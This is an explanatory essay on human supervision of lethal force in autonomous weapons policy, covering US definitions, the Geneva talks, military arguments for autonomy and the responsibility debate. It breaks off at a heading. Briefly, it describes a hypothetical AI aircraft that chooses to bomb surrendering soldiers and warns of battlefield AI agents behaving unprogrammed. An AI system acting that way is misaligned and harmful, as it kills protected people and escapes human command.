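# Human Supervision of Lethal Force in Policy on Autonomous Weapons

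## What is an autonomous weapon, and what roles can a person have in its use?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and use force against them "without further intervention by an operator". Such weapons have existed for decades. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on defense policy at the Pentagon, give two examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*: the Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which the United States fielded in the 1980s. Both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human.

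The pressure to use AI more widely in war is more recent. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts that in June 2026 the White House ordered the executive branch to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfare. The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. Whether a military can meet both requirements depends on what a person does when one of these weapons fires, which varies a good deal by weapon and mission.

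### Selection, engagement and the loop

Target selection means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and engagement means using force against them. A report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe quotes a more detailed definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war. In that definition, selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and attacking includes neutralizing, damaging and destroying. US usage is narrower. Under the directive, a weapon that finds vehicles, tracks them, identifies them as potential targets and shows them to an operator has not selected any of them if the operator decides which ones to engage.

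Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch without further help from the crew, also count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the chosen targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not, so an operator who sends a weapon after any tank of a given model has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

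An autonomous weapon selects its targets itself. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means that an operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Supervision does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, because the weapon still needs no input from the operator to fire. Public discussion often blurs this distinction.

People outside the Pentagon more often describe a person's role in terms of a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, matches these terms to the Pentagon's. A person is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and engages targets alone. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, instead equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous. It classes the Navy's Phalanx gun as out of the loop,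 even though a person may be able to control it, because human reactions are so much slower than the gun's. The two sources differ partly over terminology and partly over whether a nominal chance to intervene should count as supervision.

Under either vocabulary, a weapon's category depends on the human role. The Congressional Research Service says the US definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Just Security notes that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, arguably meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. A new drone with far better software does not meet it if an operator must pick every target.

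### One munition, three uses

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target, destroying itself. Suppose one carries a camera, a radio link and software that recognizes armored vehicles. An operator could use it in at least three ways.

| Use | US category | Loop label | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator picks a vehicle on the screen, and the munition follows and hits it | Semi-autonomous | In | No strike |
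| The munition picks a vehicle, and the operator can veto the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous | On | The munition strikes |
| The munition searches an area alone and hits what matches its target description | Autonomous, without supervision | Out | The munition strikes, and nobody can stop it |

When the operator picks the vehicle to attack, losing the radio link late in the flight changes little, because a person has already selected the target. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked roughly this way. Operators flew the munition until its final dive, and its guidance could pursue the target they had chosen if the link dropped.

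With a veto, the weapon attacks unless the operator stops it, rather than waiting for approval. How useful the veto is depends on how many seconds pass between the alert and the impact, what the screen shows, and whether the link survives enemy jamming. If jamming cuts the link, the weapon is in effect searching for targets without supervision, unless its designers made it break off when it loses contact.

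When a weapon searches for targets alone, a person has still chosen the area, the time and the kind of target, but not the particular vehicle it attacks. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, reportedly works this way, and Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous.

*Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the UN talks on these weapons in Geneva, describes how the same missile can be semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on its use. US practice classes it as semi-autonomous if an operator fires it at a tank the operator has identified, and as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter and find tanks on its own. The directive allows weapons with both modes but generally requires senior review, an extra approval by top Pentagon officials. Anduril, an American defense company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said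 in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each attack. The Altius could be an autonomous weapon, but it is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by standard procedure.

When a weapon's classification depends on how it is used, outsiders have difficulty checking it. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this. Taking a captured drone apart might show what it could do, but not necessarily whether a person or the drone chose the target.

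The Geneva talks have instead moved toward a test of capability. States there once described these weapons in very different ways, ranging in a United Nations summary from April 2018 from a rules-based system with an autonomous mode to a machine that understands "higher level intent". On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed by consensus on a working characterization, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) analyzes. The characterization covers a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a person operating it. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair stressed that the purpose of the design and the system's main function do not matter. On that reading, the example munition might count as a lethal autonomous weapon even when its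 operator picks the vehicle. This is not certain, because the same paragraph deals separately with a specific group of targets that the people planning the attack have determined themselves.

Even the idea of a group that a person has selected can be hard to apply in practice. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts them one by one, the directive does not make clear whether it is still carrying out the commander's selection or making its own.

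Analysts also disagree about whether targeting software counts as a weapon system. Horowitz and Kahn do not count software that recommends targets to commanders, since people decide whether to pass those targets on. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The dispute also affects the loop labels, because a person may approve every strike and still contribute very little to the decision. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, the United States observed that an operator who presses the approval button by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment".

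### Where people can shape a use of force

People can influence the use of force at other points besides the moment of the strike. The 2018 US paper takes up a scheme of four "touch points" from the chair of the Geneva talks, running from research to "Use & Abort". For the loitering munition, these can be divided further into eight.

1. Design. Engineers choose the sensors, the target descriptions and the controls, and decide what happens when the link fails. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand.
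2. Testing. Testers try the munition in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and look for behavior that nobody anticipated.
3. Legal review. Lawyers check, before the military buys or modifies the weapon, that it is consistent with domestic and international law.
4. Mission planning. Commanders set the area, the time window and the permitted targets. The US paper compares a system confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same ground.
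5. Activation. Someone switches the weapon on or launches it. When the munition searches alone, this may be the last human decision before the strike.
6. Engagement. The operator picks the target, approves it, or watches the weapon pick.
7. Aborting. The operator calls off the attack, or the weapon breaks it off under limits that people set earlier. A ceasefire between authorization and impact, to take the US paper's example, could make even a strike on an authorized target "unintended".
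8. Review afterwards. Investigators study what went wrong, and the lessons go back into design and training. Studies of accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft led the United States to put more weight on training operators and on following set procedures.

Other countries divide the process differently. Australia describes a "system of control" with nine stages, starting with the government's strategic priorities (Opinio Juris, *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, 2024). The guiding principles that states have affirmed in Geneva, reproduced in a United Nations (2022) paper, also call for human responsibility throughout a weapon's life cycle.

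Few would deny that human influence at the early points matters, but it is harder to say whether it can replace influence at the end. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control or oversight during selection and engagement, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgment and control before the weapon selects a target.

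### Three duties under the law of war

Three duties under the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, come up throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would violate either of the other two duties.

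These duties fall on people and states. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2020 that machines cannot bear them and that people do not escape responsibility by using a weapon with autonomous functions. In the US view, the munition therefore does not have to be able to judge whether a truck is a military objective. A commander can make that judgment in advance, for instance by confining the munition to a place where only military vehicles are present.

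How well this works depends on how much can change after launch. The ICRC (2026) argues that users must allow for every reasonably foreseeable change across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, and that they can do so only under strict constraints. A tank in open desert poses few problems. A civilian truck carrying ammunition is a military objective only because of its present use, and a soldier who surrenders gains protection at once. If a bus full of civilians stops beside the target 20 minutes after launch, the commander did not consider it in the earlier proportionality judgment, and in a solitary search there may be nobody able to make a new one.

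### Which documents bind whom

The documents that set rules on the human role differ greatly in authority. A directive is an order from a department's leaders to their own organization. Directive 3000.09 binds the military services, commands and agencies, but the Pentagon's leadership can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review it requires in cases of urgent military need. A presidential memorandum ranks higher because it applies to the whole executive branch, though a later president can revoke it. CSIS reports that in a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the secretary of defense to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

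Strategies set goals and priorities, and rarely contain a rule that an officer could break. Doctrine is guidance on how forces should fight, which commanders normally follow but can depart from when circumstances demand. This discretion matters because some weapons able to operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security.

A statute binds the Pentagon until Congress changes it. Recent US statutes on the directive deal mainly with disclosure. One requires the secretary to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that has not become law, would go further and write a policy on autonomous weapons into the US Code.

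A political declaration is a public promise by governments that has no legal force. The State Department issued one on the military use of AI in November 2023, and the Congressional Research Service counted 58 states that had endorsed it a year later. A treaty binds the states that join it. The Geneva talks take place under one, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The text of September 2026 is not a treaty, but nearly 130 countries agreed to it as a first step toward talks on a possible one, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the text was adopted, Turkey put on record that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgment set no standard beyond existing law.

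## Why do military policy documents call for more autonomous weapons?

Governments and militaries give seven main reasons for wanting more autonomy in weapons. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people and keep fighting when an enemy jams their communications. Militaries could field them in larger numbers, at lower cost and with fewer operators. They can keep soldiers out of danger and may strike more precisely. Rivals may also field them first. Some of these reasons call for a weapon that selects its own targets, but for others, a drone that flies itself and leaves the choice of target to a person would be enough. US documents rarely distinguish between the two.

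### Two kinds of speed

Some weapons already in service are justified by the need to react quickly. A mortar shell can land within seconds of its detection, too soon for a crew to discuss whether to shoot it down. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, gives the example of C-RAM, a land-based version of the Navy's Phalanx gun that fires at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Part of the paper's case for C-RAM is the protection of civilians. Troops under fire tend to shoot back at once, with little time for precautions, but a gun that intercepts the shells gives them "additional time to develop a considered response".

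One objection to the argument from speed is that a weapon that fires faster than people can think can also make a mistake faster than they can correct it, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. The argument also applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. It fits defense against a mortar shell, which has nobody aboard and arrives at a time the defender cannot choose, but it is weaker for an attack on a parked truck, because the attacker can often wait.

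In the newest US documents, speed mostly means instead how quickly the military adopts AI. The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, set out its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* in a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, described military AI in the memorandum as a race in which "speed wins". GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth told the department to measure how quickly it learns and adopts AI, and to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that no statute imposes, and the "blockers" that Hegseth wants to eliminate include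 some in testing and certification. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomy face a funding review.

All of this concerns how soon troops get a new system, not how fast a weapon must fire. A military could buy better drones every month and still have an operator pick each target. Of the memorandum's seven flagship projects, the closest to autonomous weapons is probably Swarm Forge, which pairs elite units with technology developers to try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for planning and decision support, up to "kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). The unclassified text contains no call for a weapon that selects its own targets, but the memorandum also has a classified annex.

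Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being, roughly, how closely an AI system does what people intend. The memorandum offers no evidence for this comparison, and which risk is greater probably varies from system to system. Soldiers may die if a counter-drone gun arrives a year late, but they may also die if it arrives on time and mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy. A military finds out through testing whether a gun makes such mistakes. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy requires a weapon to be retested when machine learning or some other change alters the way it operates. If the 30-day target for new models were ever applied to weapons, testers would have to repeat that work many times a year.

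The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) makes a broader case that AI can "help protect our warfighters", allow precise operations that limit harm to civilians, and preserve the country's technical lead over its adversaries. Its passage on adoption orders agencies to find missions in which AI would help and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. That interpretation fits the adoption passage better than the whole memorandum, which also promises "rigorous oversight" and requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it.

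NSPM-11 offers little argument for autonomous weapons in particular. It orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, but apart from that directive's title, it mentions autonomy only once, in a sentence about what America's competitors are building.

### When the radio link fails

Jamming gives militaries a reason to let weapons choose their own targets. An enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by blocking its radio link. According to the Congressional Research Service, the main expected use of lethal autonomous weapons is to operate where communications are poor or absent and traditional systems might not work.

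How much autonomy a weapon needs depends on when it loses its link to the operator. Losing the link matters little if the operator has already picked the target. If the enemy jams the whole area, the operator never sees a target to pick. The military must then send a weapon that can find targets by itself, aim a weapon at a location the military already knows, or leave the target alone.

Jamming also prevents operators from calling the weapon back. Under US policy, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must either break off or get more input from an operator, and a jammed weapon can only break off. Control therefore depends largely on limits that engineers and commanders set beforehand, such as a time after which the weapon disarms itself. In 2018, the United States listed such mechanisms among the humanitarian benefits of autonomy. Some are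 old. Anti-aircraft guns, for example, often fire rounds that destroy themselves in the air so that those that miss do not fall on houses. However, a timer only limits how long a weapon is dangerous, not what it attacks before the time runs out.

There is a strong case that militaries need autonomous weapons when jamming is likely, but little public evidence on how well the weapons choose targets in those conditions. The manufacturer disputes the best-known report, which is about Kargu-2 drones in Libya.

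### Numbers, cost and crews

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive drones and other autonomous vehicles within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the purpose was to keep pace with China by using equipment Hicks called "small, smart, cheap, and many". The reasoning is that a force can afford to lose cheap drones, and that an enemy may use up its expensive interceptors before the drones run out.

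Hicks's plan did not itself require weapons that choose their own targets, and officials insisted that humans would always be in control. But the experts Bajak consulted expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, particularly once militaries used drones in swarms. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, said the Pentagon's AI was then mostly helping people make sense of information, and that none of it was "running around on its own".

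The sums have since grown. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* reported a proposal for an additional $54 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", along with $20.6 billion for defenses against drones. Because the larger figure includes remotely operated systems, it doesn't show how much the Pentagon wants to spend on weapons that select targets.

Low cost alone is a poor argument for letting weapons select their own targets. A drone's price depends on its motors, explosives and electronics and on how many are made, and a drone that a person flies by hand can be very cheap. Target recognition software may raise the price, because it needs a better camera and processor, but it could still save money if more of the drones hit something. If a drone costs *c* and hits its target with probability *p*, the average cost of a hit is *c*/*p*. In an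 invented example, a $1,000 drone that hits one time in five costs $5,000 a hit, and adding $500 of electronics that doubled the hit rate would lower this to $3,750. Guidance that takes over after an operator has picked the target could produce the same saving. A hit on the wrong vehicle also counts as a success in this calculation unless *p* is defined to exclude it.

Smarter software also would not fix the shortages that worry Congress most. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that military operations in 2026 had exposed shallow stocks of munitions, limited industrial capacity and slow purchasing of new technology. The committee recommended steady yearly increases in funding and doubted that "one-time infusions of cash" would be enough.

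Another argument for autonomy is that it lets the same number of people do more. Drones that take off, navigate and keep formation by themselves let one person direct several, so a force can fly more drones than it has pilots. The United States also pointed out in 2018 that commanders may have hours of surveillance video to review, and that software that picks out objects of interest lets analysts cover more of it.

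These savings are real but may be smaller than claimed, because machines that need no pilot still need people to maintain them, plan their missions and understand their faults. The Pentagon, for example, is introducing new job specialties in every service for what Hegseth calls "autonomous warfighters". A person who directs fifty drones also has less attention for each attack than a person who flies one, so some of the saving in crews may come from taking less care over each target.

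### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, the largest organizational change so far. A four-star general or admiral would lead it. According to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026), it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, at the same level as the commands that run operations in whole regions of the world.

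In April Hegseth told lawmakers about a smaller "sub-unified" command, which would sit beneath an existing combatant command (DefenseScoop, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and put a four-star command for robot warfare into its version of the annual defense bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Two other commands have similar names and are easily confused with this one. US Southern Command is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Joint Base San Antonio describes as a way to disrupt drug cartels and respond to natural disasters in Latin America. The Army has also created a separate autonomy command (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*).

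Secretary Hegseth's reasons had more to do with purchasing and adaptation than with machines making decisions. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported his view that the war in Ukraine shows a military needs a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt", not that one type of drone wins wars. Hegseth wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to work together and change equipment quickly, with money and decisions closer to the front. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) also presented the command as a response to an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technology.

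The approved mission statement has the same emphasis. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and by "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. An "unmanned" vehicle is one with nobody on board, so the term covers both a drone that a pilot steers from a trailer and a munition that finds and attacks targets on its own.

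A preparatory team called Project Agincourt has a year to set the command up. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, leads it together with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Their memo of 30 November set these target dates:

| Target date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
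| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on powers to buy equipment and on "service-like" authorities |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Congress must still authorize the new unified combatant command in statute, and the Pentagon also wants legislation giving it some of the powers of a military service. The start-up money is to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by simple majority, but Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt. West and Strasiser wrote that if no legislation comes, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so parts of the project might go ahead under powers the Pentagon already has.

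Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army, but Vincent pointed out that France went on to win the war. An early advantage in cheap weapons may not last once the other side adapts, although Hegseth could answer that this is why the command's job is to adapt faster. Measuring success is a harder problem. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarizes an open letter in which West and Strasiser say they intend to judge the project by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution that the military can scale up. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", but a measure of fielding speed would not by itself detect a weapon that reaches the troops quickly and attacks the wrong things.

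### Fewer soldiers at risk

One reason is that machines can take risks in place of soldiers, such as going first into a street where an ambush may be waiting. In a 2018 paper, the United States argued that this can also protect civilians, because soldiers who are not under fire can hold off and watch for longer. The paper calls this "tactical patience" and gives the examples of remotely piloted aircraft and ground robots that scout ahead of a patrol.

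In these examples, distance protects the soldiers, and a person can steer the machine remotely. Autonomous target selection helps mainly where the machine is too far away for the control link to work, or where the radio range is so short that the operator has to stay near the front. Automatic defenses such as C-RAM also protect troops, but the argument for automating them is reaction speed.

Critics could object that leaders may use force more often when it puts fewer of their own soldiers at risk. The 2018 paper looks at benefits within a given fight and does not consider whether there would be more fights. The objection applies to remotely piloted drones as much as to autonomous ones, so it is a reason for caution about distant warfare in general. The paper also describes how patience could reduce civilian casualties but does not show how much it has reduced them.

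### Precision

The same paper contains the fullest official argument that autonomy spares civilians. Much of it concerns software rather than weapons, and a person can use this software and still pick every target. Programs can search video for signs of civilians, and planners already use software to estimate collateral damage in minutes, which once took hours or days. Better estimates might lead a commander to choose another weapon or angle of attack.

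The United States argued that more accurate munitions allow smaller warheads and fewer shots. One missile then under development was meant to deliver a 10-pound warhead within a meter of its target. In Vietnam, the Thanh Hoa bridge survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

That example is weak support for autonomous target selection, because somebody has to point the laser, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover munitions that an operator guides by laser. The paper also cites the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that uses its own radar to find its target after launch. The paper describes missiles of this type as able to "select and engage" a target, but the target is the one the operator intends to hit, so such a missile would normally be semi-autonomous under the directive. The CBU-105 bomb is closer to autonomous selection. It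 releases smaller munitions that use their own sensors to detect and attack individual tanks and armored vehicles, whereas an older cluster bomb would scatter explosives over the whole area.

Even there, the evidence is about hitting a tank and avoiding the ground around it, and a weapon that precise can still hit the wrong target. To show that autonomous selection protects civilians, a government would have to compare how often machines and people choose the wrong target under similar conditions, and the 2018 paper makes no such comparison. Machines might make fewer mistakes in some settings, since the paper is right that commanders acting in good faith sometimes mistake civilians for combatants. But its examples mostly show the value of good guidance and good information, and militaries can have both without letting machines choose targets.

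### Fear of rivals

US officials have said that the country "may be compelled" to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is already developing them. In June 2026, the White House stated that competitors already use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Hegseth's January memorandum refers to an "AI arms race".

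These statements contain two conflicting arguments. The defensive argument is that the United States would build such weapons only because others had. The other is that it should keep its lead whatever other countries do, which means it cannot wait for rivals to build the weapons first. The White House wants a "decisive and enduring AI advantage", and an older Congressional Research Service report, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already linked autonomy to Pentagon plans for "continued U.S. asymmetric advantage in combat".

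A well-known weakness of the defensive argument is that rivals can use it too. A planner in Beijing who reads that Washington sees military AI as a race won by speed has good reason to speed up, and an American planner can then cite China's acceleration as confirmation. Both can be honest and still end up with weapons they would rather not have built. The fear does have some basis. Russia's V2U is reportedly in use, and Bajak noted in 2023 that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had all stayed out of the American declaration on responsible military AI. However, staying out of a declaration is weak evidence about what a country is building, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development".

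Jammers, nets, guns and interceptors might stop an autonomous drone, so the best answer to one may not be another autonomous weapon. The proposed spending on counter-drone systems suggests that the Pentagon agrees. The argument that a military needs autonomous weapons because of its rivals is strong when an enemy attacks so fast, or with so many drones at once, that defenders who approve each shot would lose, but it then rests on the earlier argument about speed and numbers.

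### Which reasons need a weapon that selects its own targets?

The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, as a separate use of autonomy, selecting "specific targets that the commander or operator did not know of" when they activated the weapon. Reasons for autonomy require an autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, only if they depend on that use or on firing before anyone could approve the shot.

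| Reason | When a person can still pick the target | When the weapon must select alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction speed | The target stays put, or somebody can follow it | Shells, missiles or massed drones arrive within seconds |
| Jamming | The link fails after the operator has chosen | The link fails before anyone has seen the target |
| Numbers and cost | Cheap drones fly themselves and home in on a chosen target | More targets appear at once than people can assess |
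| Fewer operators | One person directs several drones | The same condition as for numbers |
| Safety of troops | A crew works from a distance | The mission goes beyond the reach of any link |
| Precision | Guidance and better information reduce misses | Machines recognize targets better than people, which remains to be shown |
| Rivals | Defenses under human direction still work | A rival's speed or numbers defeat those defenses |

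Two entries in the right-hand column are well founded. Automatic defense against incoming munitions has been used for decades, and an operator can at least watch the gun and switch it off. Hunting for unseen targets under jamming is also a real military need, but it is attack rather than defense, often over a wide area, and nobody can intervene. We can therefore infer little about it from evidence that automatic defense works.

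The entry on numbers depends on staffing as much as on technology. Suppose 60 drones each find a possible target within the same five minutes, and an operator needs 30 seconds to assess one. Each operator can assess ten in that time, so the force needs six operators and working links to all 60 drones. With two operators, it could assess only 20 in time. It would have to let the other 40 drones wait, cut each assessment from 30 seconds to ten, or let the drones decide without an operator.

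## Why require a human at all?

A force with 60 drones and too few operators can let some drones attack without anyone checking their targets. The loss depends on what the operators were there to do. Governments, lawyers and philosophers give five main purposes for keeping a person involved: carrying out legal duties, keeping someone responsible, respecting the people killed, catching the machine's mistakes and preserving the chain of command. A commander could serve some of these purposes hours before the strike, but others require someone to be watching when the weapon fires.

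### Duties that only people can carry out

The law of war addresses its rules to people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, for example, places some duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that machines can do some of the technical work, but argues that people must decide whether an attack is lawful.

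The paper also says that people must decide by the time they activate the weapon. It treats activation as the start of the attack because that is the last point at which a person can assess it. Several treaty rules on mines similarly apply when soldiers lay the mine, not when someone steps on it. On this view, the weapon should attack only things whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike.

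The United States and the ICRC both allow a commander to make the legal judgment before launch, and they differ mainly over how much the commander can foresee. Neither view requires an operator to watch every strike. The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful supports human supervision after launch, since someone has to notice the change and be able to stop the weapon. If jamming makes that impossible, a critic could argue that the military chose to send a weapon it might not be able to recall.

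Perhaps the law mentions only people because its drafters never imagined that anything else could choose a target. That would give states a reason to reconsider the rules, but a military would still have to follow them in the meantime.

### Someone to answer for a death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument about responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

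1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this the least that soldiers owe their enemies. The families of the dead also deserve to know who was responsible and why, and without a responsible person nobody could prosecute war crimes.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left home.
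3. The commander is not responsible either, if the machine really chose its own target. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but the shell makes no choices.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a machine that feels nothing does not suffer when somebody switches it off or destroys it.
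5. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for the deaths, and it is unethical to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too immature to be morally responsible for what they do.

Sparrow's argument is about machines with aims of their own. He accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were much like other long-range weapons that can go astray, and this is probably still true of a munition that attacks whatever looks like a tank. AI agents that set goals and make plans are closer to the aircraft he imagined. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that agents in battlefield management software could behave in ways nobody programmed, and so produce unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting.

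The usual reply is that the people who design, buy and deploy a weapon remain answerable for it. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, turn Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers against the argument. Children in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in northern Uganda, have killed many people, and there is little doubt that responsibility lies with the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped arm the children and lead them into action. In the same way, people who give a weapon to a machine that is not competent to use it are responsible for what it does, and that responsibility can extend up to generals and politicians.

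Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault. An engineer who builds a bridge to a sensible standard is not to blame if the heaviest rain in 300 years brings it down. They therefore think the main moral questions are how reliable a weapon has to be and whether it spreads risk fairly, and they want governments to regulate its design and manufacture.

Others reject different steps of Sparrow's argument. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that a robot cannot be a proper subject of punishment.

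Simpson and Müller make the stronger argument about present weapons, because somebody decided to use each of them and could have decided not to. They do less to answer Sparrow's concern that it is unfair to hold a commander responsible for what the machine does if the commander could not have foreseen it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* describes the same difficulty in criminal law. A machine has no guilty mind, so its operator is a better candidate for blame, but blaming the operator may seem unfair if the machine acted unpredictably. Volunteering for responsibility makes the blame fairer only if the volunteer understands the weapon and is free to refuse.

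Sparrow thought that having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem of responsibility for a while, but expected speed and jamming to push militaries into dropping the requirement. Even with the requirement in place, approval may not solve the problem. A pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as hostile relies on the software for the most important judgment. Responsibility therefore requires someone who understands the weapon well enough to answer for its use, which is a "tracing" condition in theories of meaningful human control. An operator who can only press "approve" may be blamed for convenience without meeting that condition.

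### Respect for the people killed

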